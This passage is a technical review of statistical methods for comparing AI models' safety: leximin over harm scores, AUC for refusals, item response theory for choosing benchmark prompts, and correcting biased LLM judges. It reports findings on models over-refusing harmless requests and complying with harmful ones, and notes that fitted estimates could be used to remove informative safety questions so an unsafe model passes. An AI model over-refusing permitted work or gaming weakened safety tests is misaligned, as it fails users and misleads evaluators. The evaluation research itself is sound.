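The tie-breaking idea behind lexicographic precision also works on a model's harm scores across prompts. Diaz (2024) develops it in *Pessimistic Evaluation* for any system that gets a score on each request, whether its output is a ranked list or text.

The argument begins with the philosopher John Rawls's claim that people who didn't know which position they would occupy would choose the arrangement whose worst position is best. Averaging leads to a different choice, since large benefits for some users can outweigh harm to others. Libraries, which aim to give everyone equal access, have reason to prefer Rawls's rule. Diaz also notes that worst-case analysis is useful for assessing safety.

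Comparing systems on their worst score creates too many ties. In a TREC passage search task from 2021, 83% of the systems tied on their worst nDCG over the top ten results. Most systems fail completely on some query, so their worst score is zero.

Leximin, short for lexicographic minimum, breaks these ties. For harm scores it works like this:

1. Sort each model's harm scores across prompts from highest to lowest.
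2. Compare the highest scores. If they differ, prefer the model with the lower one.
3. If they match, compare the second-highest scores, and continue down the lists until two scores differ.

All 110 systems in a 2004 news search test tied when scored by their worst nDCG over the top ten results. Leximin and the ordinary average each left only two tied. Leximin therefore breaks ties that worst-case scoring creates, but these results give no reason to expect it to leave fewer ties than an average.

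Leximin ranks systems differently from averaging. On the same data, with average precision as the measure, tau between the two rankings was 0.47, so about a quarter of the pairs of systems were in opposite orders. Across 27 data sets, tau ranged from 0.21 to 0.91.

For yes-or-no verdicts, leximin ranks models in the same order as the failure rate. Suppose one model fails 10 of 200 prompts and another fails 16. With each failure scored 1 and sorted first, the first model's list is 10 ones followed by 190 zeros, and the second's is 16 ones followed by 184 zeros. The lists first differ at the eleventh place, where the first model has a 0 and the second has a 1. The model with fewer failures always reaches a 0 first, so leximin prefers it, and the two tie only when their failure rates are equal. Diaz makes the same point about any measure with only two possible values.

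This depends on both models having the same number of verdicts. If dropping disputed responses leaves one model with 10 failures in 100 verdicts and the other with 11 in 200, leximin ranks the first model above the second, although the first fails nearly twice as often.

Leximin therefore needs graded scores to be of any use. Take two models with these harm scores on five prompts:

- First model: 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5
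- Second model: 0.9, 0.6, 0, 0, 0

The two models' worst scores are equal, so leximin compares their next-worst scores and ranks the first model higher because 0.5 is lower than 0.6. The mean ranks the second model higher, since its average is 0.30 and the first model's is 0.58.

A developer might prefer leximin if a 0.6 is a usable recipe for a weapon and a 0.5 is a vague answer that helps nobody. In an average, the three harmless responses would offset the recipe. Leximin also ranks a new version as safer whenever a safeguard lowers the harm on one prompt and leaves the rest unchanged, even if only through a tie-break. The worst score and a tail average might not change in that case.

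Its drawback is that a difference of 0.1 on one prompt outweighs a difference of 1.5 on the other three. If the judge's ratings typically vary by 0.1, chance decided the comparison. Fine-grained scores make the problem worse because the two models' worst scores are then rarely equal, so the result usually depends on one response from each model.

Coarser grades make leximin more reliable, but it still picks the wrong model more often than the failure rate does. On a scale from 0 to 4, leximin first compares how many responses got a 4, and compares the number of 3s only if those counts are equal. Suppose two models fail on 5% and 12% of 200 prompts, and each failure is equally likely to get any grade from 1 to 4. The models will average 2.5 and 6 responses at grade 4. If their failures are unrelated, leximin will rank the less safe model ahead about 8% of the time, compared with less than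 1% for the failure rate.

Statistical inference is also difficult. Diaz describes leximin as "not statistical by definition", because it concerns the worst case and not the expected one. The usual tests of discriminative power show what this means in practice:

- A randomisation test needs a gap between the two models, but leximin names a winner without giving one.
- A bootstrap leaves any given prompt out of about 37% of redraws, including the one with the worst response. The result can therefore change often for reasons that have little to do with the rest of the test.
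- A larger test usually finds a worse worst case, so results from 200 prompts and 2,000 prompts aren't comparable.

An evaluator could still report the share of redraws in which one model stays ahead. Diaz measured only ties and agreement between rankings, so there is no evidence yet on how many pairs of systems leximin separates reliably.

A smoothed version of leximin compares averages of k neighbouring scores. With k = 1 it is ordinary leximin, and with k equal to the number of prompts it compares means. In the five-prompt example, the first model still ranks higher at k = 2, where its worst two scores average 0.70 and the second model's average 0.75. At k = 3 the averages are 0.63 and 0.50, so the second model ranks higher. The first comparison at each k is between tail averages, and the later ones only break ties.

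### Ranking requests instead of responses

A safety test contains a natural ranked list if it includes harmless requests as well as harmful ones. The evaluator can sort all the requests by how often the model refuses them, and the harmful ones should rank highest.

The area under the curve, or AUC, measures how well refusal rates separate harmful requests from harmless ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request has a higher refusal rate than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. The curve plots the share of harmful requests refused against the share of harmless ones refused as the threshold changes. Suppose a model refuses three harmful requests 90%, 70% and 40% of the time, and three harmless ones 50%, 20% and 10% of the time. The harmful request has the higher refusal rate in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. If refusal rates were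 unrelated to whether requests were harmful, the AUC would be about 0.5.

AUC uses the whole list without nDCG's arbitrary discount, and it doesn't depend on how many of the test's requests are harmful. The reason to include harmless requests is that a model's behaviour on one kind of request may be a poor predictor of its behaviour on the other. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests in 21 models. Airavata, for example, refused 40.7% of harmless requests but still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. With only 21 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41, so a moderate trade-off is still possible.

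AUC also needs graded data. If the evaluator has one refuse-or-answer verdict per request, and the model refuses a share H of harmful requests and F of harmless ones, then

AUC = (1 + H − F) / 2

which is Youden's J on a different scale. Airavata would score about 0.74 if every harmful request it didn't comply with counts as a refusal.

Gupta and Tanwisuth calculate AUC from d′ instead, using

AUC = Φ(d′ / √2)

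where Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. The model in the earlier example that refused 80% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones has a d′ of 2.12, so its AUC is 0.93. The first formula gives 0.85, because it treats all refused requests as tied. The second fills in the rest of the curve by assuming that the evidence for harmful and harmless requests follows two bell curves of equal width. Gupta and Tanwisuth caution that they didn't trace the curve by varying a threshold. An AUC obtained this way always ranks models in the same order as d′.

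A real AUC requires several responses per request or some other graded score. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026), models rated the harm of each request from 1 to 5 before answering it in a separate conversation. Sorting the requests by these ratings would take little effort, but it would measure how harmful a model rates a request, and the model might still answer one it rated as very harmful.

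AUC can't replace the attack success rate. If a model refuses every harmful request 20% of the time and every harmless one 10% of the time, ranking the requests by refusal rate puts all the harmful ones above the harmless ones. With enough responses to each request, the AUC would be 1, even though the model would fulfil harmful requests 80% of the time.

### Comparing two groups pair by pair

The rank-biserial correlation applies the same counting to any two groups. It is the share of favourable pairs minus the share of unfavourable ones, among all pairs with one member from each group. It runs from −1 to 1 and equals 2 × AUC − 1. In the example with six requests, it is 8/9 − 1/9, or 0.78.

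*Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025) tested it against the outcome that a bias metric is supposed to predict. Ten language models scored job applicants' résumés and students' essays, and the highest-scoring candidates filled a fixed number of places. The researchers then measured how much the share selected differed between groups, both among all candidates and among qualified candidates only. The table shows how closely four bias metrics correlated with these gaps.

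| Metric | Résumés, all | Résumés, qualified | Essays, all | Essays, qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Difference in average score | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Earth mover's distance | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | −0.19 | 0.48 | 0.79 | −0.19 |

The last two measure how far apart the groups' score distributions are. All three of the usual metrics did reasonably well on essay selection but badly on résumés, where a few extreme scores distorted the averages. Suppose three candidates from one group score 0.99, 0.99 and 0.50, and three from another all score 0.98. The second group has the higher average, but if there are two places, the first group gets both. The rank-biserial correlation is 0.33 in favour of the first group.

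The strong result follows partly from the setup, because both the selection and the metric depend on the order of the scores. This is also the best argument for the metric, since one based on order fits the decision better than one based on averages when a model's output will be used to pick the top candidates. The models were small or old by current standards, and the researchers simulated the selection, so the exact correlations may not carry over to real hiring.

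Cyberey and colleagues also used nDCG appropriately, to compare rankings of models. They ranked the ten models from least to most biased under each metric, then compared each ranking with the one based on actual selection gaps. nDCG fits here because a model ranking is a real ordered list, and someone choosing a model cares most about the top of it. The rank-biserial ranking scored at least 0.95 on both tasks, which is less impressive than it sounds because nDCG is high for almost any order when the list includes every model. With ten models whose gains are 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1, a random order averages 0.83 and a completely reversed one gets 0.67. Kendall's tau would average 0 for a random order and give −1 for a reversed one, which is easier to interpret.

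An evaluator can use the rank-biserial correlation to compare two models' harm scores. For each prompt, the evaluator compares every response from one model with every response from the other, and counts how often each model's response is more harmful. The correlation uses all the responses and doesn't depend on the spacing of the grades. With yes-or-no verdicts, it equals the difference between the two failure rates.

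However, the correlation ignores how much worse one response is than another, which matters most when failures are rare. Suppose model P gives vague unsafe responses to ten of 200 prompts, and model Q gives detailed ones to ten. If the models fail independently, Q's response is worse on about 5% of prompts and P's on about 4.75%. The correlation is 0.0025, practically a tie, even though the models' average grades are 2.4 standard errors apart.

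## Does it help to weight prompts by how well they separate models?

A failure rate counts every prompt equally, but some prompts separate models better than others. If nearly every model refuses a request, it can't help much in showing which model is safer. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates how well each prompt separates models. Evaluators can use these estimates to weight the prompts or to send only the most useful ones.

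### The two-parameter model

The two-parameter version gives each language model a trait t (here, its safety) and each prompt a difficulty b and a discrimination a. The chance of a safe response follows a logistic curve:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(t − b)))

When a model's trait equals the prompt's difficulty, P is 50%. P rises towards 100% as the trait increases, and a higher discrimination makes the rise steeper. To fit the curves, the evaluator needs a table of past verdicts, with one row per language model and one column per prompt. A program then finds the values of t, a and b that best fit the table. It usually assumes that the traits follow a bell curve, with 0 for an average model and 1 for a model one standard deviation above average.

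Item information measures how much a prompt helps to pin down a model's trait:

information = a²P(1 − P)

The total information is the sum of the information from each prompt, and the standard error of the trait estimate is 1 divided by the square root of that total. The table compares three kinds of prompt for one model.

| Discrimination (a) | Chance of a safe response (P) | Information | Prompts needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
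|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1.00 | 25 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.08 | about 320 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.06 | 400 |

Suppose a second model's trait level is 0.3 higher. On prompts like those in the first row, the two models would respond safely 50% and 65% of the time, and an evaluator would need about 180 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. On prompts like those in the second row, the rates would be 98.0% and 98.9%, and the evaluator would need about 3,000 prompts per model for the same chance.

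When every model answers the same prompts, the order of the estimated traits depends only on a weighted sum of the verdicts:

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ

where x is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. Each prompt's weight is its discrimination. Difficulty affects the order only if the models answer different prompts.

*Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that two models can have the same failure rate but different traits. Suppose each model fails 10 of 200 prompts. If one fails on prompts with a discrimination of 2 and the other on prompts with a discrimination of 0.5, the first loses 20 points from its weighted sum and the second loses 5. The first model ranks as less safe, but its failures may not be more harmful, because a prompt gets a high weight when the models that pass it also tend to pass the others. A request for a weapon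 recipe could easily get a lower weight than a request for an insulting joke.

### Models that all score near 100%

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fitted this model to six safety benchmarks. One was Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 human-written hostile prompts, on which 67 of 77 models gave safe responses more than 95% of the time. The estimated traits of those 67 models ranged from 1.19 to 6.06, so two models with similar-looking scores of 95.7% and 99.9% could be nearly five units apart.

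This is weaker evidence of better separation than it seems. A score of 95.7% means 43 failures in 1,000, and 99.9% means one. The gap between those failure rates is about 6.5 standard errors, so comparing the raw rates is enough to detect it without item response theory.

The trait scale stretches small gaps near 100%, but it stretches the noise too. If all the prompts had a discrimination of 1 and the same difficulty, the standard error of the trait would be about 0.15 for the model with 43 failures and 0.7 for the model with one failure. Spagliardi and colleagues don't test how many pairs of models differ significantly, so their results don't show whether the trait has more discriminative power than the failure rate.

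The two measures also rank the models almost identically. Spagliardi and colleagues compare rankings with Spearman's rho, which runs from −1 to 1 like Kendall's tau but accounts for how many places each model moves. Rho was at least 0.97 on every benchmark.

### Choosing each prompt from the previous answers

The stronger case for item response theory is that it could make tests cheaper. An adaptive test chooses different prompts for different models:

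1. Start with a trait estimate of 0.
2. Send the prompt that gives the most information at the current estimate.
3. Judge the response and update the estimate, which rises after a safe response and falls after an unsafe one.
4. Repeat with the remaining prompts until the budget runs out.

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) developed this procedure for tests of knowledge and reasoning. In a simulated training run, the most informative questions were very easy at the start and very difficult at the end. On MMLU, scores from the adaptive test fluctuated less between saved versions of a model than scores from a random selection of fifty times as many questions. The adaptive test also better predicted how models would rank on a related test.

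Spagliardi and colleagues applied the same procedure to safety. They repeatedly set aside ten models, fitted the curves to the rest, and counted how many prompts the adaptive test needed for its ranking of the ten to reach a rho of 0.90 with the full benchmark's ranking. The last two columns of the table compare the adaptive test with a test of the same number of random prompts.

| Benchmark | Prompts in full | Adaptive prompts needed | Rho, adaptive | Rho, random |
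|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Using six prompts instead of 5,694 shortens the test by 99.9%, though Spagliardi and colleagues gave 99.7% in their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. On the same benchmark, 38 random prompts reached a rho of 0.93, so choosing prompts carefully adds comparatively little to the reduction. Random selection did slightly better than careful selection on HarmBench and much better on SafetyBench, where it needed about 556 prompts to reach 0.90.

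A ranking with a rho of 0.90 can also contain mistakes that matter. If ten models swap places in neighbouring pairs (first with second, third with fourth, and so on), rho is still 0.94. A six-prompt test might sort models into strong and weak groups, but it would be a poor basis for choosing between two similar ones.

Adaptive prompts also have the practical drawback that each model gets a different test. So Spagliardi and colleagues also built fixed subsets by repeatedly adding the prompt that most reduced the total standard error across the models. On AIR-Bench, this method saved 99.8%, almost as much as the adaptive test.

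### When safety is more than one trait

All of these calculations give each model a single safety trait. Suppose a benchmark has 80 direct requests for harmful content and 20 prompts that hide a malicious instruction in a document, and success on one kind barely predicts success on the other. The fitted trait will mostly reflect the direct requests. If the direct requests have a discrimination of 2 and the hidden instructions have 0.4, the hidden instructions get less than 5% of the total weight. A model that fails all 20 of them and passes the rest has a failure rate of 20%, but its weighted failure rate is under 5%. A short test would probably leave out all 20, since at the same P each gives one twenty-fifth as much information as a direct request.

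Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for separate traits in a much larger data set, covering 192 models and eight benchmarks with 5,255 prompts. The UK AI Security Institute published their study, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, in August. They estimated each model's trait on each benchmark separately, then used factor analysis on the 134 models with a valid verdict on every prompt to find which traits rise and fall together. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%.

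They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness combines four benchmarks. Three reward refusing harmful requests, and the fourth, OR-Bench-Hard, rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that did well on two of the first three, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A stricter model refuses more of both kinds of request, so the factor resembles the refusal threshold in signal detection theory. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness.

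The third factor, contextual harm, is less certain. Some statistical criteria favoured two factors, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues consider it well established only that at least two are needed. The contextual harm factor rests on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two benchmarks that the researchers scored by matching strings of text, so it could partly reflect the scoring method. Its name also doesn't fit AdvBench well, because AdvBench contains ordinary harmful requests.

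An average across benchmarks can be hard to estimate if they reward opposite behaviour. Estimates from 25 random prompts had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the eight-benchmark average. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores raised the correlation to 0.82, a larger gain than any tested method of choosing prompts produced. But models then score higher for refusing harmless requests, so a high average may not be desirable.

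### How accurate are the short tests?

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a fixed 25-prompt test for each factor and tried it on models they had left out of the fit. The errors below are root mean squared errors, so large misses count more than small ones.

| Factor | Error, chosen prompts | Error, random prompts | Rank correlation, chosen | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
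| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Choosing the prompts reduced the error by 24% for refusal strictness, 15% for truthfulness and only 3% for contextual harm. Even the best of these tests is too imprecise to separate models with similar scores. If the errors for two models are independent, their refusal scores would have to differ by about 0.13 for the 25-prompt test to separate them reliably.

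On three of the eight benchmarks (HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard), adaptive tests of ten prompts had errors 18% to 34% lower than tests of ten random prompts. With 25 prompts the advantage shrank to between 4% and 21%, and with 50 prompts random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks. Adaptive testing helps most when a developer can run only a few dozen prompts, for example to check every saved version of a model during training. It helps much less when an evaluator already plans to use several hundred.

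Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also come close to measuring discriminative power. They estimate that 40-prompt tests could distinguish 99.5% of the 8,911 pairs of models on at least one benchmark. This standard is easy to meet, because each pair has eight chances to differ and the models range from very small to very large. Telling two models apart also doesn't establish which is safer. The 41 remaining pairs had similar traits on every benchmark, yet half of them disagreed on more than 1,000 individual prompts, so models can fail at the same rate but on very different sets of prompts.

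### Safety prompts that follow reasoning

A prompt can also separate models because some of them reason better. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, extends item response theory to several traits, so that a model's result on a prompt can depend on more than one. Ai2 fitted it to 100 open-weight models (which anyone can download) on six reasoning and ten safety benchmarks, with more than 34,000 questions in all. The fitting used no information about what each benchmark was meant to measure. It produced two main traits, which Ai2 identified as general reasoning and safety.

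The table shows how strongly scores on some of the benchmarks correlate with each trait. It leaves out the signs, because the direction of a fitted trait is arbitrary.

| Benchmark | Intended subject | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| WildJailbreak | Attacks, plus some harmless requests | 0.14 | 0.90 |
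| XSTest | Harmful and harmless requests | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | Dangerous knowledge | 0.89 | 0.21 |

BBQ scores track reasoning ability far more closely than safety. One of its questions describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi, and a model can get it wrong by mixing up who did what, without relying on any stereotype about age. This could be one reason models rank differently on BBQ than on other safety benchmarks. On WMDP, models that reason better get lower safety scores, because the benchmark counts failing to give the dangerous answer as safe.

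Groups of prompts within a benchmark can also differ in how closely their scores correlate with safety. Scores on HarmBench's copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, correlate with safety much less than scores on its other questions do. Scores on WildJailbreak's harmless requests correlate more with reasoning than with safety, but the overall score doesn't show this because those requests are only 250 of the 2,250 prompts.

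These correlations might be weaker among current models. Ai2 used only models released by March 2025, and the link between BBQ and reasoning could fade once every model understands the questions. The traits also depend on which benchmarks go into the analysis. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included no general reasoning tests, so they couldn't have separated reasoning from safety in the same way. Their truthfulness factor may partly reflect reasoning, since one of the factor's two benchmarks is TruthfulQA, which Hofmann and colleagues use to track general ability during training.

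BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of a model's results on individual questions when those results were left out of its data, compared with 70% for a method based on the model's average score. But the plain average was slightly better for ranking models on randomly chosen new questions. This isn't surprising, since a random set of questions gives each one equal weight, though it is a reason against replacing the failure rate with a fitted trait when comparing models. BenchMIRT is more useful for finding out what a benchmark measures.

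### How reliable are the weights?

Safety benchmarks have thousands of prompts and at most a few hundred models, whereas school exams often have thousands of test-takers and perhaps fifty questions. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 combinations of conditions based on six language model benchmarks and compared four common ways of fitting the curves. The classical methods sometimes couldn't handle large benchmarks. The faster ones could produce unreliable rankings and unreliable estimates for individual prompts when there were few models or when the models' traits didn't follow a bell curve.

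Both problems could affect the results of Spagliardi and colleagues, who used variational inference, one of the four methods. They had only 29 models for SafetyBench and set aside ten for testing, so they had to estimate two numbers for each of more than 11,000 prompts from 19 models. That may be why random selection did so much better on SafetyBench. The models' traits for Anthropic Red Team also don't fit the assumed bell curve, which would put about 12% of models above 1.19, when at least 87% were that high.

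Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had far more models, but their weights were still uncertain. They split the models into two halves, fitted each half separately, and picked the 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in one half. In the other half, those prompts kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. When they added a statistical assumption that pulls extreme values towards the middle, the figures rose to 68% and 76%. Prompts that look exceptionally good at separating models look that way partly by chance, and an evaluator who skips this correction will choose many of them because of that chance.

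The evidence for weighting prompts differently is fairly good but not unanimous. Likelihood-ratio tests rejected equal weights on all eight benchmarks, but the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises a statistical model for each extra parameter, favoured equal weights on seven. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute this to the size of the penalty, and note that the estimated discriminations vary about tenfold within each benchmark.

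Difficulty seems easier to estimate than discrimination. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) fitted curves to 12 models on tests of mathematics and programming, then refitted them with each model left out in turn. The original and refitted difficulty estimates had an average correlation of at least 0.97 on every benchmark. This is a mild test, because each refit shares 11 of its 12 models with the original. The test also doesn't cover the discrimination values that an evaluator would use as weights.

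Other researchers can check weights like these only if they have the verdict on each prompt. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing this data and uses it to examine the quality of individual questions.

### Failures that older models didn't have

Even perfectly estimated weights depend on the models used to estimate them. If every past model passed a prompt, there is no way to measure how well it separates models, so Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed such prompts before fitting, along with those that every model failed. That makes sense for comparing the models they had, but without those prompts an evaluator could miss a new model fulfilling a request that all its predecessors refused. The evaluator would want to know about that more than about most other failures.

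Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 prompts, and a change in training causes a new model to fail 30 that no earlier model failed. The full benchmark would show the failure rate rising by three percentage points. A random sample of 25 prompts would include at least one of the 30 about 54% of the time. A 25-prompt test chosen to best separate earlier models would include none of them, because every earlier model passed them.

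Ai2 warns that someone could use the same estimates to find and remove the most informative safety questions, leaving a weaker benchmark that an unsafe model could pass.

An evaluator can reduce the risk of missing new failures by adding a random sample from the full benchmark to every short test and reporting the failure rate on that sample separately. The curves also need refitting as models change, which requires running the full benchmark on many new models and uses up some of the money the short tests save.

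## When does a metric separate models for the wrong reason?

A difference between two models can be statistically significant and recur on new prompts without being a difference in safety. The metric that ranks models by name is an artificial example. In real comparisons, the judge may treat the models differently, some prompts may not be harmful, or the score may depend on something other than safety, such as capability.

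### A judge that is harder on one model

A measured failure rate includes the judge's false alarms as well as the failures it catches. If a is a model's true failure rate, TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of unsafe responses that the judge flags, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of safe responses that it flags, then

expected measured rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each fail half the time and the judge classifies about 80% of each model's responses correctly, yet the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. Those figures imply that the judge misses about 24% of the first model's failures and wrongly flags about 16% of its safe responses. For the second model, it misses about 10% of failures and wrongly flags about 30% of safe responses.

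| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 50% | 50% |
| Unsafe responses flagged (TPR) | 76% | 90% |
| Safe responses flagged (FPR) | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured failure rate | 46% | 60% |

On 200 prompts, the 14-point gap is 2.8 standard errors, and a new set of prompts would reverse the models' order less than 1% of the time. More prompts would only make the false difference more statistically significant. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, since that accuracy is the same for both models.

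When failures are rare, the judge's false alarms matter most. Suppose two models each fail on 2% of prompts, and the judge catches 80% of both models' unsafe responses but flags 1% of one model's safe responses and 6% of the other's. The measured failure rates are 2.6% and 7.5%, a statistically significant difference on 200 prompts. A worst-of-K rate makes the problem worse.

Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which Anthropic's Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of responding safely that two judges often flagged as harmful. The judges rarely made this mistake with other models. In the same research, a rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku a failure rate of 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, while a ChatGPT judge gave them 64% and 36%, so at least one judge ranked the two models in the wrong order. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each model,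 but few studies do.

### Checking and correcting the judge

To measure these errors, the evaluator needs human labels for a random sample of each model's responses. The annotators shouldn't know which model wrote a response or what the judge decided. Once the evaluator has estimated the TPR and FPR for a model, rearranging the formula gives its true failure rate:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

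This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for errors in medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both apply it to language models used as judges. In the example, it gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 for the first model and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 for the second. Both equal 50%, so the gap disappears.

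Using one correction for all the models would avoid the expense of labelling every model's responses, but it would widen the false gap from 14 points to 23. With the average TPR of 83% and FPR of 23%, the corrected rates would be 38% and 62%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, explains why a shared correction is risky. The correction divides by TPR − FPR, which is Youden's J for the judge, so the worse the judge, the more the correction magnifies any mismatch between models. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, but acknowledges that a small difference doesn't guarantee that a shared correction will work. In the example, J is 0.60 for both models, and the shared correction still fails because the judge is stricter with the second. Comparing TPR and FPR separately is safer.

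Fiedler also tested several corrections on exam questions with known answers. On biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows the lead that each method estimated when Mistral Large was the judge.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One correction for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
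| A separate correction for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++ | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

PPI++ starts from the human labels. Suppose people find that 52% of the responses in a labelled sample are unsafe, while the judge flags 63% of that sample and 60% of the full test. The sample seems to have a slightly higher share of unsafe responses than the full test, so PPI++ lowers the 52% by some fraction of the three-point difference. The fraction shrinks as the judge gets worse, and if the judge is useless, PPI++ keeps the human estimate unchanged.

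In the biology test, PPI++ was the only method to put the right model ahead, but it overstated the lead, and its interval excluded the true value. The judge's J on Gemma's answers was 0.09, so its verdicts on them were close to guesses. An evaluator with a judge this poor needs a better judge or many more human labels.

When failures are rare, having people read every response the judge flags is more efficient than estimating the judge's FPR. An FPR of 5% estimated from 100 safe responses has a standard error of 2.2 points, which is more than the entire failure rate of a model that fails 2% of the time. On 1,000 responses from that model, a judge with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5% would flag about 65, of which 16 would be unsafe. Reading those 65 would remove all the false alarms. About four unsafe responses would remain among the other 935, and a random sample of 200 of those would miss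 all four 38% of the time. But missing them would lower the measured failure rate by only 0.4 points.

### Rewording the judge's instructions

The same judge can produce very different failure rates when its instructions are reworded. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge six models' responses to 400 HarmBench requests under 12 sets of instructions. The instructions asked for either a verdict on each claim in the response or one overall verdict, and either told the judge it was a safety expert or used neutral language. Each of these four combinations had three wordings, and all 12 sets used the same definition of harm.

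DeepSeek V3's failure rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across sets of instructions, while GPT-4.1's stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%. The gap between the two models was about 5 standard errors under one set and 12 under another. The second set separates these models better, but Zhang collected no human labels, so it isn't clear which set is more accurate.

The order of the models changed less than their scores. The mean Kendall's tau between two sets of instructions was 0.89, so on average fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models was ranked differently. Under all 12 sets, DeepSeek V3 was the least safe and MiniMax M2 was the safest or tied for safest.

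The reversals were mostly among middle-ranked models. Zhang redrew the requests with a bootstrap and counted a flip whenever any two of the 12 sets of instructions disagreed on which model was safer. By this count, the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flipped in 84% of redraws, which overstates how much the sets disagreed. In the original data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was safer under nine sets, GLM-5 was safer under two, and they tied under one.

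Most of the variation came from copyright requests. Their failure rate changed by up to 39.6 points between sets of instructions, compared with at most 5.4 points for any other category. Copyright requests make up a quarter of the test, so they could account for about 10 of the 12 points by which the six models' average failure rate varied. People can reasonably disagree about whether paraphrasing a protected text is harmful, and Ai2's BenchMIRT analysis found that HarmBench's copyright questions track safety less closely than its other questions. Reporting copyright results separately would probably make the rest of the score much less sensitive to wording.

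### Judges with different ideas of safety

Judges may also disagree about what a safe response is. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six judges to assess GPT-4o-mini's responses on six criteria, including safety, refusal, helpfulness and warnings. Three hundred of the requests involved automated decisions or advice in regulated fields such as finance, and 56 involved more obvious harms such as violence. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only judge to rate most of the responses in the first group as unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice.

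The researchers also translated the exchanges into five languages to test whether each judge would give the same verdicts. On the safety of advice, a judge called Command A gave the same verdict 98.7% of the time. But its Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.09. Command A gave almost every response the same verdict, so its verdicts would have matched across languages even if they had depended little on the text. High raw agreement is therefore weak evidence that a judge is reliable when nearly all the responses are safe. The judges were more consistent on the obvious harms, where alpha for safety ranged from 0.37 to 0.80.

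All the responses came from one model, so the study could not rank models. But with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, a model that readily gives financial advice would probably look much less safe than a cautious one, while with most of the other judges the two would probably look about equally safe. Evaluators can't use human labels to settle which result is right until they decide whether such advice counts as a failure.

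### Does a second judge help?

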